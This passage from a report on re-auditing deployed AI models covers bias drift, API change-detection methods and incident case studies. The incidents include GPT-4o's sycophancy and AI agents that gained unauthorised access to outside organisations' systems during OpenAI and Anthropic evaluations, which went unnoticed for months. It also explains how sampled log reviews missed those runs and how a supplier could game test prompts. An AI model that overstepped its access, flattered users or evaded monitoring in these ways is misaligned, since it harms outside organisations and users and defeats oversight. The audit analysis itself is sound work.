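By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Of the original four models, Facchini could re-test only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was still available under the same name.

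Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering a default setting. In product drift, the provider retires the model, replaces it, or redirects requests for it to another one. An auditor who sees only the replies can't always tell which has happened.

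### The model that kept its name

The table shows how each characteristic affected the amount GPT-4.1 invested. The figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. Facchini used White American names as the baseline for the origin groups, and American universities as the baseline for the Chinese and British ones.

| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
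|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage for elite universities fell to about four fifths of its original size, from roughly €17,000 to €13,000. The 95% intervals for d are 0.42 to 0.52 in the first year and 0.32 to 0.42 in the second. These intervals assume that every call is independent, although many calls share a founder's name. When Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine effects, no single change was statistically significant, but the nine changes taken together were (p = 0.005). The evidence that the overall pattern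 changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one effect did.

Suppose an auditor had required each of the nine effects to stay within 0.20 in either direction, a conventional value for a small effect that Facchini uses as a benchmark but not as a test of compliance. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 would have breached four of these limits. A year later, it would have met three of those four but breached a new one, because the advantage for women had risen from 0.18 to 0.22. Five weeks after that, the advantage was back at 0.18. Movements that small are within the model's ordinary variation, so a result close to a limit can change from pass to fail without any real change in the system.

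Most of the nine effects shrank, so an auditor who carried the 2025 results forward would mainly have overstated the bias, but would still have been right about the largest effect.

A smaller re-test that covered only British and Chinese universities could easily have missed the fall in the elite advantage. In an exploratory breakdown, the advantage fell from about €29,000 to €18,000 among founders who had studied in the United States, but hardly changed among those who had studied in Britain or China.

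It is less clear how much two runs of an unchanged model normally differ. GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change between September and October 2026, which suggests that the difference over the year was real. But the elite advantage for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, under the same model name and settings, and the change remained significant after correction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each run only once, so it is unclear from the study whether Anthropic changed Claude or the difference was noise.

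### What carried over to the replacements

The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with d ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. In October, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, including one for a bookkeeping tool and one for a physiotherapy app. The advantage was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33. The three combinations without a significant advantage all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

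The size of the bias was much less stable. For each of the other five models, the largest advantage across the six pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. That is a bigger difference than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. However, the pitches always ran in the same order, so some of the difference could be due to when each call was made. An auditor who measured the bias on one pitch would have had a poor estimate for the others, even in the same week.

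A replacement model could also show the bias in a different measure. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts among funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds. But if rejected founders are counted as receiving nothing, the gap more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000.

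The change in the elite advantage remained significant under the strictest correction only for DeepSeek, though the nine effects taken together differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day, but in the other three pairs tested the successor a year after the original.

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because developers train them on similar data, but that the evidence from an audit applies to one model on one date. The first claim is well supported for elite education. The second is weaker, because it rests on one author, one task and one model that remained available throughout the year, and Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The study also provides little evidence about passes, because every model favoured elite founders and there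 was no clean result on that question for a later audit to overturn. A preference for elite degrees isn't unlawful, and Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair.

### Notice periods and re-audits

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The notice they promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral state six months, Anthropic 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks, while Google states no minimum for stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months instead of six. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

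These periods are all shorter than the year that a New York bias audit can remain in use, and they cover only retirement. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 and recorded the change in a changelog. An auditor who looked only at the replies would not have known about it.

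Facchini therefore proposes re-auditing after events that change the model, such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a new version label, instead of at fixed intervals. Providers would have to announce these events and name the exact version in every response. This is sensible for product drift, because the auditor would have known to test DeepSeek's successor and could have seen that the bias had moved.

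The proposal is less convincing for version drift, and the study's most striking result may be a case of it. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, a month after the second round had found a different pattern. Claude's responses carried the same version label in September and October. A re-audit triggered by announcements would have missed both changes, while a yearly audit would have caught the first.

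Grading time is another obstacle to repeating an audit of this size. A program can read an amount in euros, but a person would need 450 hours to grade 5,400 conversations at five minutes each. Even with that many conversations, the results were quite uncertain. By the stricter calculation that allows for shared names, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.18 in the elite advantage, nearly twice the fall it observed in GPT-4.1.

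### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), covered a much shorter period. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the changes were not hidden, but the company had said little about what differed.

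Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Of 100 sensitive questions that the models were supposed to refuse, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. An auditor who re-tested only GPT-4 would have been wrong to assume that GPT-3.5 had also improved at refusing these questions.

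Some of the apparent decline came from the way Chen and colleagues scored the replies. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped the testing software from running it. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, against 52% for March.

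*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, argued that the study confused behaviour with ability because it tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and was equally bad at the task both times. Chen and colleagues later added composites of their own and still found a large drop. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with small factors, while the later version of the study included even numbers and multiples of five, which GPT-4 could recognise easily in March.

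The objection matters less for an audit than for a claim that GPT-4 was getting worse. If the retailer's refund program expects a bare number and the assistant starts adding formatting marks around it, refunds stop, no matter how capable the model is. The June version did better or worse depending on whether the obligation was to produce correct code or code that runs without editing. Zou, who co-wrote the study, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say whether either model was improving in general.

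Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary at random, which any repeated audit needs to do. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions. When they gave each version the survey twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could explain only a small part of the 27%.

Later studies have found changes of very different sizes. ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT's answers over time, mostly found shifts of less than 5% on common benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes both studies and notes that neither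 reports the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of no change is hard to interpret.

### Detecting a change from outside

An auditor can find out whether a model has changed without repeating the whole audit, by comparing a sample of its current replies with an earlier sample. No human grader is needed, because the comparison doesn't involve judging whether the replies are good.

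*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether a model has changed. Suppose a retailer's auditor sends a supplier's model the same 25 prompts in January and July, and collects about ten replies to each prompt both times. A program compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same word or word fragment. If the model hasn't changed, a January reply should resemble a July reply as closely as it resembles another January reply.

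Say that two January replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two July replies, but that a January reply and a July reply match at only 9. The distance between the two samples is then

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If nothing had changed, the distance between the two months' replies would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the program shuffles the replies between the two months many times and counts how often the shuffled samples are at least that far apart.

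With these sample sizes and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the model's weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run, and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest loss of precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 were serving models that differed from the weights Meta had published.

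Those audits had Meta's weights for comparison. The retailer's auditor has no trusted copy of the closed model, so it must use the January sample instead. It also can't use tests that require a trusted copy, such as one by Zhu and colleagues that, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically needs 100 replies from that copy to each prompt. The January sample can reveal later changes, but not whether the supplier was already providing something different from what it had promised.

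Auditors can detect much smaller changes if the supplier reveals output probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one word fragment in reply, and record the probabilities of the likeliest fragments. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over several. They tried it on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The score in the table is roughly the chance that an altered model looks more different from the original than the original does from itself, so a test no better than guessing would score 0.5.

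| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Tracking output probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the two best scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking probabilities is that it costs less. Tracking probabilities could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example, but all three methods had trouble when the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

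Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, if changes came at random times, the chance of at least one between the retailer's January and July audits would be about 35%. The rate varied widely between companies. The hosting company Fireworks had 2.2 a year per service, while the 19 OpenAI services had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate for the OpenAI services could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. No provider confirmed a change. The threshold for reporting one was deliberately high, so the count probably leaves out many smaller changes.

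Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned output probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two different first words are almost equally likely. At the minimum randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time. On one of these prompts it alternates between two, and even a tiny change to the model can make it settle on one of them. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried. The method needs only the text of the replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

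### What a detected change leaves unknown

These tests could fix one of the larger weaknesses of a change trigger, because the auditor would no longer depend on the supplier to report updates. But the auditor can't tell from an alarm what the supplier changed, since new hardware, a different safety filter and a retrained model can all shift the probabilities of the reply to "x". The auditor also can't tell from those shifts whether the assistant still keeps customers' orders private.

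The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of Llama services with the difference in their scores on programming problems. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in those differences. A harmless change of wording may produce a larger shift than a change that affects only the conversations in which the assistant decides on refunds.

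An alarm therefore gives the auditor no grounds for picking 20 obligations over the other 80. The auditor would have to test all 100 briefly, as after a known change to the weights. At ten conversations each, that would take a human grader about 83 hours, which is manageable once or twice a year. But a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year, leading to 1,500 hours of grading, which is too much. The auditor would need a stricter threshold, and would then miss some of the smaller changes.

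The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. A test of the first word can miss a change that affects only the length of replies, and a supplier could learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them as before. The January sample should remain the reference, since small daily changes can add up. Even a perfect test of the supplier's model would not detect new kinds of questions from customers, or a breach that the January audit missed.

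## Incidents in which limited testing missed a failure

Outsiders who monitor a deployed model can see that it has changed, but they rarely learn what the company tested before changing it. After a serious failure, companies sometimes publish that information. Their accounts show what the tests left out, but each describes a single case, so they can't be used to estimate how often testing fails.

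### Missing, skipped and weak tests

An audit can miss a failure because no test covers the obligation, because a test exists but nothing triggered it, or because the auditor ran the test on too few cases or on cases too unlike real use.

All of these could happen to the retailer. If its assistant pressures customers into buying delivery insurance and nobody has written a test for that, no audit will find it. In July the auditor skipped the test that would have shown that the notice identifying the assistant as a machine was missing. In January the auditor ran too few conversations to find the exposed orders.

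Only the skipped test is a problem specific to partial re-testing. A full audit using the same tests would have found the missing notice, but not the sales pressure, and probably not the exposed orders.

After an incident, investigators can often find out why testing missed the failure by running every existing test on the version that failed. If one of the tests detects the failure, the company skipped a test it needed. If they all pass, the necessary test was missing or too weak, and re-testing everything would not have helped.

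### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change affected reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably encouraged sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened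 its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI evaluated its mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

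Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results everywhere else and chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

No test in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related behaviour such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

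OpenAI therefore missed the failure because it had no test for it, and repeating its existing checks would have produced the same good results. The A/B test may even have been biased towards the faulty version, because it measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem. Testing with more users would not have corrected any such bias.

An auditor could still have found the gap without running any conversations, by going through the Model Spec and checking which test covered each rule. A full audit is more likely to include this check if it starts from the list of obligations, because an audit that starts from the existing tests will leave out the rules those tests don't cover every time.

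The experts' conversations were the part of the process best suited to finding an unlisted problem, because the experts were free to notice anything. They did raise a vague warning, but OpenAI had no rule for handling one that conflicted with the numbers. An auditor who adds open-ended testing needs to decide beforehand what result would delay a release.

OpenAI detected the failure quickly, about three days after it began releasing the model to the public. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback for the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

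OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would let problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and would have volunteers try some models before general release. The sycophancy tests should catch a recurrence of the same failure. The other changes are more useful against failures nobody has identified in advance, though OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything.

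OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. An outside auditor who re-tested only after announcements would have had no reason to test it. The company now says it will announce subtle updates too.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some replies from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company took weeks to find them.

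The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

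The share of users who had a bad reply was higher than these percentages. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during this period. Later messages in a conversation also tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. An auditor who tested only a few long conversations could have missed the fault, because most messages in each conversation would have gone to the same server.

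On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU system sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the relevant code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the deeper compiler fault, which the workaround had also been masking.

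This fault appeared only with certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests the system handles together). It also varied with unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A breach-triggered re-test of the December problem would have revealed this fault only under the right combination of conditions. Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

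### Why Anthropic's evaluations did not show the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the system themselves and release changes to a small group first. None of these checks showed the decline that users were reporting.

The evaluations missed the failure partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still finish a task and receive full marks. The evaluations were also noisy. Even if every request on the wrong servers had failed, an 80% benchmark score would at first have dropped by only about 0.6 points, less than the chance variation in a 1,000-question test.

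The tests also differed from real use. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but says it will now run them continuously on the production systems that customers use, to catch faults like the one in routing. An evaluation that sends questions directly to a correctly configured server cannot detect that other people's questions are going to the wrong servers. The retailer's auditor would make the same mistake by testing a copy of the assistant instead of the one on the website.

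The tests in these incidents were mainly weak, so running all of them again would probably not have helped. Anthropic may also have skipped re-testing quality after the load-balancing change, because people don't usually expect such a change to affect replies, but it doesn't say whether it did. If it did skip this, better rules for when to re-test would have helped only if the tests had been sensitive enough to show the damage.

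The overlap made diagnosis harder because each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates. For example, the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The complaints looked like random variation, not the result of a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with the load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially where users had not sent feedback.

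Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. According to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and acted on each by 12 September.

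An auditor in this position could easily stop too early. Fixing the corrupted text would have removed the strangest complaints while the routing fault continued, and a re-test of only the repaired fault would have passed. When several changes happen close together, a successful repair is weak evidence that the whole problem is gone.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. It also plans better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

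### CrowdStrike's content update

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The fault was in ordinary software, where investigators can trace each step exactly.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it new data describing suspicious patterns, called content, without changing the program. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of content. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

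The mismatch did no harm at first because the early content had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests passed because all 12 cases in their fixed set had a wildcard in that field.

The new type also passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released the first content based on it the same day. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report*, three more releases in April worked as expected. On 19 July the company released two more. One required a specific value in the 21st field, and computers crashed when the program tried to read a value that did not exist.

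A separate checking program had approved the faulty content because it was built on the same mistaken assumption that all 21 values would be available. An AI grader can similarly share the faults of the model it grades.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes in full the company's three reasons for releasing the content: it had tested the content type before the first release, it trusted the checking program, and the earlier releases had gone well. CrowdStrike relied on those earlier successes instead of testing the new content. They provided good evidence about the first 20 fields but none about the 21st, and more successful releases of the same kind would not have provided any, no matter how many computers received them.

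Of these incidents, CrowdStrike's is the closest to a skipped test. The company had a test environment in which the new content would probably have caused a crash, but it had tested only the first content of the new type there and relied on that result for later content. An auditor who carries a pass forward from January to July makes a similar assumption.

Even so, repeating every old test would not have prevented the crash, because all 12 stored cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The company needed to test the new content itself. Similarly, replaying January's saved conversations in July may not fully re-test an AI system. If customers have started asking about a new product, the auditor needs new conversations about it, even to test obligations that have not changed.

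CrowdStrike now tests every new piece of content, and tests each field with a specific value as well as a wildcard. It also releases content in stages, starting with small groups of computers, and lets customers choose when to receive it. Staged release works well for crashes because they appear at once, but less well for failures that take days to recognise, unless the company waits at least that long between stages. OpenAI took only about a day to release its GPT-4o update to everyone, and needed two more days to recognise the problem.

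The July crash was immediate, but the defect behind it had existed for about five months. During that time the program met any obligation not to crash customers' computers, so it would rightly have passed a test with the existing content. Only inspecting the code or testing with unusual content could have revealed the danger earlier.

### How long agents' unauthorised actions went unnoticed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during training or testing. The dates when each failure happened and when the developer found it are unusually clear.

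An OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 18 June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI says it made the discovery in mid-August. The company told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

In July, OpenAI learned that its agents had gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It then began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation work for other affected organisations and found activity involving four Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The Australian government had not noticed the access to the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems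 had failed to detect it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

The same incident prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, starting on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed it. By the next day Anthropic had found three cases among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. When Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

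Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that for most, the company only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. The three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random tenth of the records would more likely than not have included none of the six.

A review of far more records also missed a case. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant runs, and the search missed a set of them. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth case, from January, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* describes, so the case went unnoticed for between six and eight months. The size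 of the first review did not reveal the gap, because the problem was which runs the search had left out.

A breach at OpenAI in July led OpenAI and Anthropic to search for similar ones, and both found them. The EU's code of practice treats a serious incident involving a similar model as grounds for reassessment, and the Anthropic cases support that choice. But this trigger depends on someone discovering the first breach, and without the July incident the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

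Both companies also had to examine past activity. An agent's action in June is a single event, and a new test in August might not reproduce it. An auditor therefore needs complete logs as well as new test cases to check obligations about what agents do to outside systems.

### Failures that never produce a report

Incident reports leave out failures that nobody has noticed and problems that partial re-testing caught before release. They therefore cannot show what share of failures partial re-testing misses, or how often each cause is responsible.

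Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had not disclosed another incident involving its agents until Reuters made it public. Most published accounts are the companies' own explanations of their mistakes. METR's investigation of the Anthropic cases may provide a more independent account.

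The observed delays are probably shorter than the average for all failures. Suppose ten failures begin on the same day. Users notice five after a week, and the other five stay hidden for two years. Anyone who collects reports at the end of the first year will find an average delay of one week, although the true average is about a year.

Audits are also slower than other ways of finding visible failures. Users and OpenAI's own monitoring exposed the GPT-4o problem in three days, whereas quarterly audits would take about six weeks on average to find a failure that began at a random time. But in the Anthropic case from January, the affected organisation apparently did not raise the alarm, and a complete quarterly review of the logs could have found the problem months earlier.

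None of the AI incidents was clearly caused by a skipped test, the only cause specific to partial re-testing. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because there are so few incidents and the companies chose what to report. However, the incidents suggest that an auditor who switches from partial to full re-testing without improving the tests will still miss some serious failures.

For the agents' actions, the table gives only the review that found them and the delay.

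| Incident | What changed | What the company tested | What the tests left out | How the failure came to light | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training, including a new reward signal from user ratings | Ability, safety, experts' impressions, users' approval | Sycophancy | User feedback and monitoring after release | About 3 days |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | Routing of requests, then load balancing | Benchmarks, safety and performance, with spot checks and small early releases | Continuous tests on production systems | User complaints, then an investigation | Up to 30 days |
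| Claude text corruption, August 2025 | Configuration of TPU servers | The same general checks | A check for unexpected characters | The same investigation | Up to 8 days |
| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Code for choosing the next piece of text | The same general checks | The conditions that exposed the fault | The investigation and user reports | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5; up to 18 for Opus 3 |
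| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Content that used a 21st field | 12 fixed cases, a stress test and an automated check | The new content in the running program | Customers' computers crashed | Immediate; the defect was about 5 months old |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal, June 2026 | – | – | – | Review of past activity after another incident | 54 days |
| Three Anthropic cases, earliest in April 2026 | – | – | – | Search of 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
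| Fourth Anthropic case, January 2026 | – | – | – | Preparation of records for an outside review | 6 to 8 months |

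## Field studies of targeted and random inspection in other industries

Some regulators of factories, workplaces and taxes have inspected at random as well as where they expected trouble. This taught them what selective inspection misses, which they couldn't have learned from incident reports. Their records also show how firms responded in practice, which models of repeat inspection only predict.

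### Extra random inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report an experiment that began in August 2009 with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They divided 960 plants at random into two equal groups. The regulator inspected one group as usual and the other about twice as often. It had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing which plants to visit.

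The extra inspections achieved little. In one comparison in the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), 59.5% of the final pollution readings at plants with no special treatment were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised this share by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the true effect could be zero.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, because those inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose for itself. When it could choose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

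The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the regulator's freedom to direct them, so it can't separate the two effects on its own. To separate them, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

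The study's main weakness is that this ratio comes from the model, not from a direct comparison. The regulator also often failed to act on what it found. By the supplement's estimates, it took no further action about 70% of the time even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit. The small effect on pollution therefore doesn't mean that random inspections detected little.

The ratio is somewhat encouraging for the use of triggers in AI audits. If the retailer's auditor picked 20 of the 100 obligations at random, they would contain about 20% of the latent failures. A trigger three times as good would have a coverage of 60%, still below the 80% at which quarterly partial re-testing matched the yearly full audit. The comparison is loose because Duflo and colleagues measured reductions in pollution, not the share of violations found.

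If a random inspection achieves a third as much as a targeted one, a regulator that assigns one inspection in five at random reduces the total benefit by about 13%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a tenth visit to the same dirty plant is likely to achieve less than the first. Random inspections also let the regulator learn about plants it would otherwise rarely see.

### Preventing injuries in US workplaces

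The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that listed workplaces with high reported injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random choice to measure the effect of inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. A typical workplace in the study would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that period without an inspection.

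Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

OSHA had already used past injury rates to draw up its list, so this gain is in addition to any from that simple targeting. A breach trigger, like OSHA's list, relies on a record of earlier problems. The results suggest that an auditor with more information could use that record much better, for example by combining it with the number of customers each obligation affects.

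A test that is expected to find more failures may still prevent less harm. For example, an audit might prevent little harm by finding many wrongly refused refunds, because customers complain about those anyway, and prevent more by finding a smaller number of exposed orders.

In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues argue that OSHA should adopt such methods. But to estimate how much an inspection helps, a model needs data on similar workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, and choosing inspections at random is the most reliable way to get it. If OSHA inspected only the workplaces the model selected, it would gradually lose the evidence it needs to check and update the model.

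The estimated gains have not been tested in practice, because OSHA never inspected according to the new rules. The random selection also covered only workplaces already on the list, so it is weaker evidence about other workplaces. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues examine whether their results apply to those other workplaces and how valid the reported injury rates are.

Unreliable reports would hide some of the workplaces that most need an inspection. A blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, argues that injury rates direct OSHA toward many firms that comply fully and away from firms that report inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions have not yet seriously hurt anyone. Records of past harm would not reveal these latent failures. The post suggests using other warning signs, such as financial trouble or breaches of other regulations,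 but only as a hypothesis.

### What random tax audits add

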